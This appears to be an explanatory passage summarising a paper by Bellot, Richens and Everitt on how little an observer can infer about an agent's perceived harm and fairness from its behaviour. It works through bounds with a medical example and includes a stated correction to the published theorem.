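An agent with a causal model has its own estimate of the harm it does, and someone responsible for the agent may want to know it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, which Richens co-wrote, examines how much an observer can infer from the agent's decisions and their results. It represents the agent by an internal structural causal model and counts any probability that follows from the model as a belief. It assumes the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it.

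The paper defines the agent's perceived harm in the same way as expected harm, but with probabilities from the agent's own model and a utility of 1 or 0. Because the agent is grounded, its model agrees with the success rates that the observer sees, p for the decision and q for the default. The perceived harm must then satisfy:

max{0, q − p} ≤ perceived harm ≤ min{q, 1 − p}

(The published theorem has p + q − 1 as the second quantity in the lower limit and p in place of 1 − p in the upper one. Those are the limits on the share of people who would do well under both options. For either treatment in the medical example, they would put the harm between 30% and 50%, although only 20% of patients die.)

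With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the corrected limits are 0 and 20%. An observer could watch an agent prescribe treatment 2 to any number of patients and still not be able to tell whether the agent's model implied that the drug harmed nobody or that it harmed everyone who died after taking it.

The paper finds that an agent's view of its own fairness is harder to infer. It defines unfairness as how much a person's expected utility would change if they had belonged to a different group, such as another sex. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range compatible with the agent's behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer could therefore never show from behaviour alone that the agent considered its decisions unfair.

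All these limits are for an agent whose predictions are exactly right, and they widen if the predictions are only approximately right. Bellot, Richens and Everitt see the results as a reason to design an agent's causal model deliberately, or to find ways to infer it, so that people don't have to judge safety from behaviour alone.
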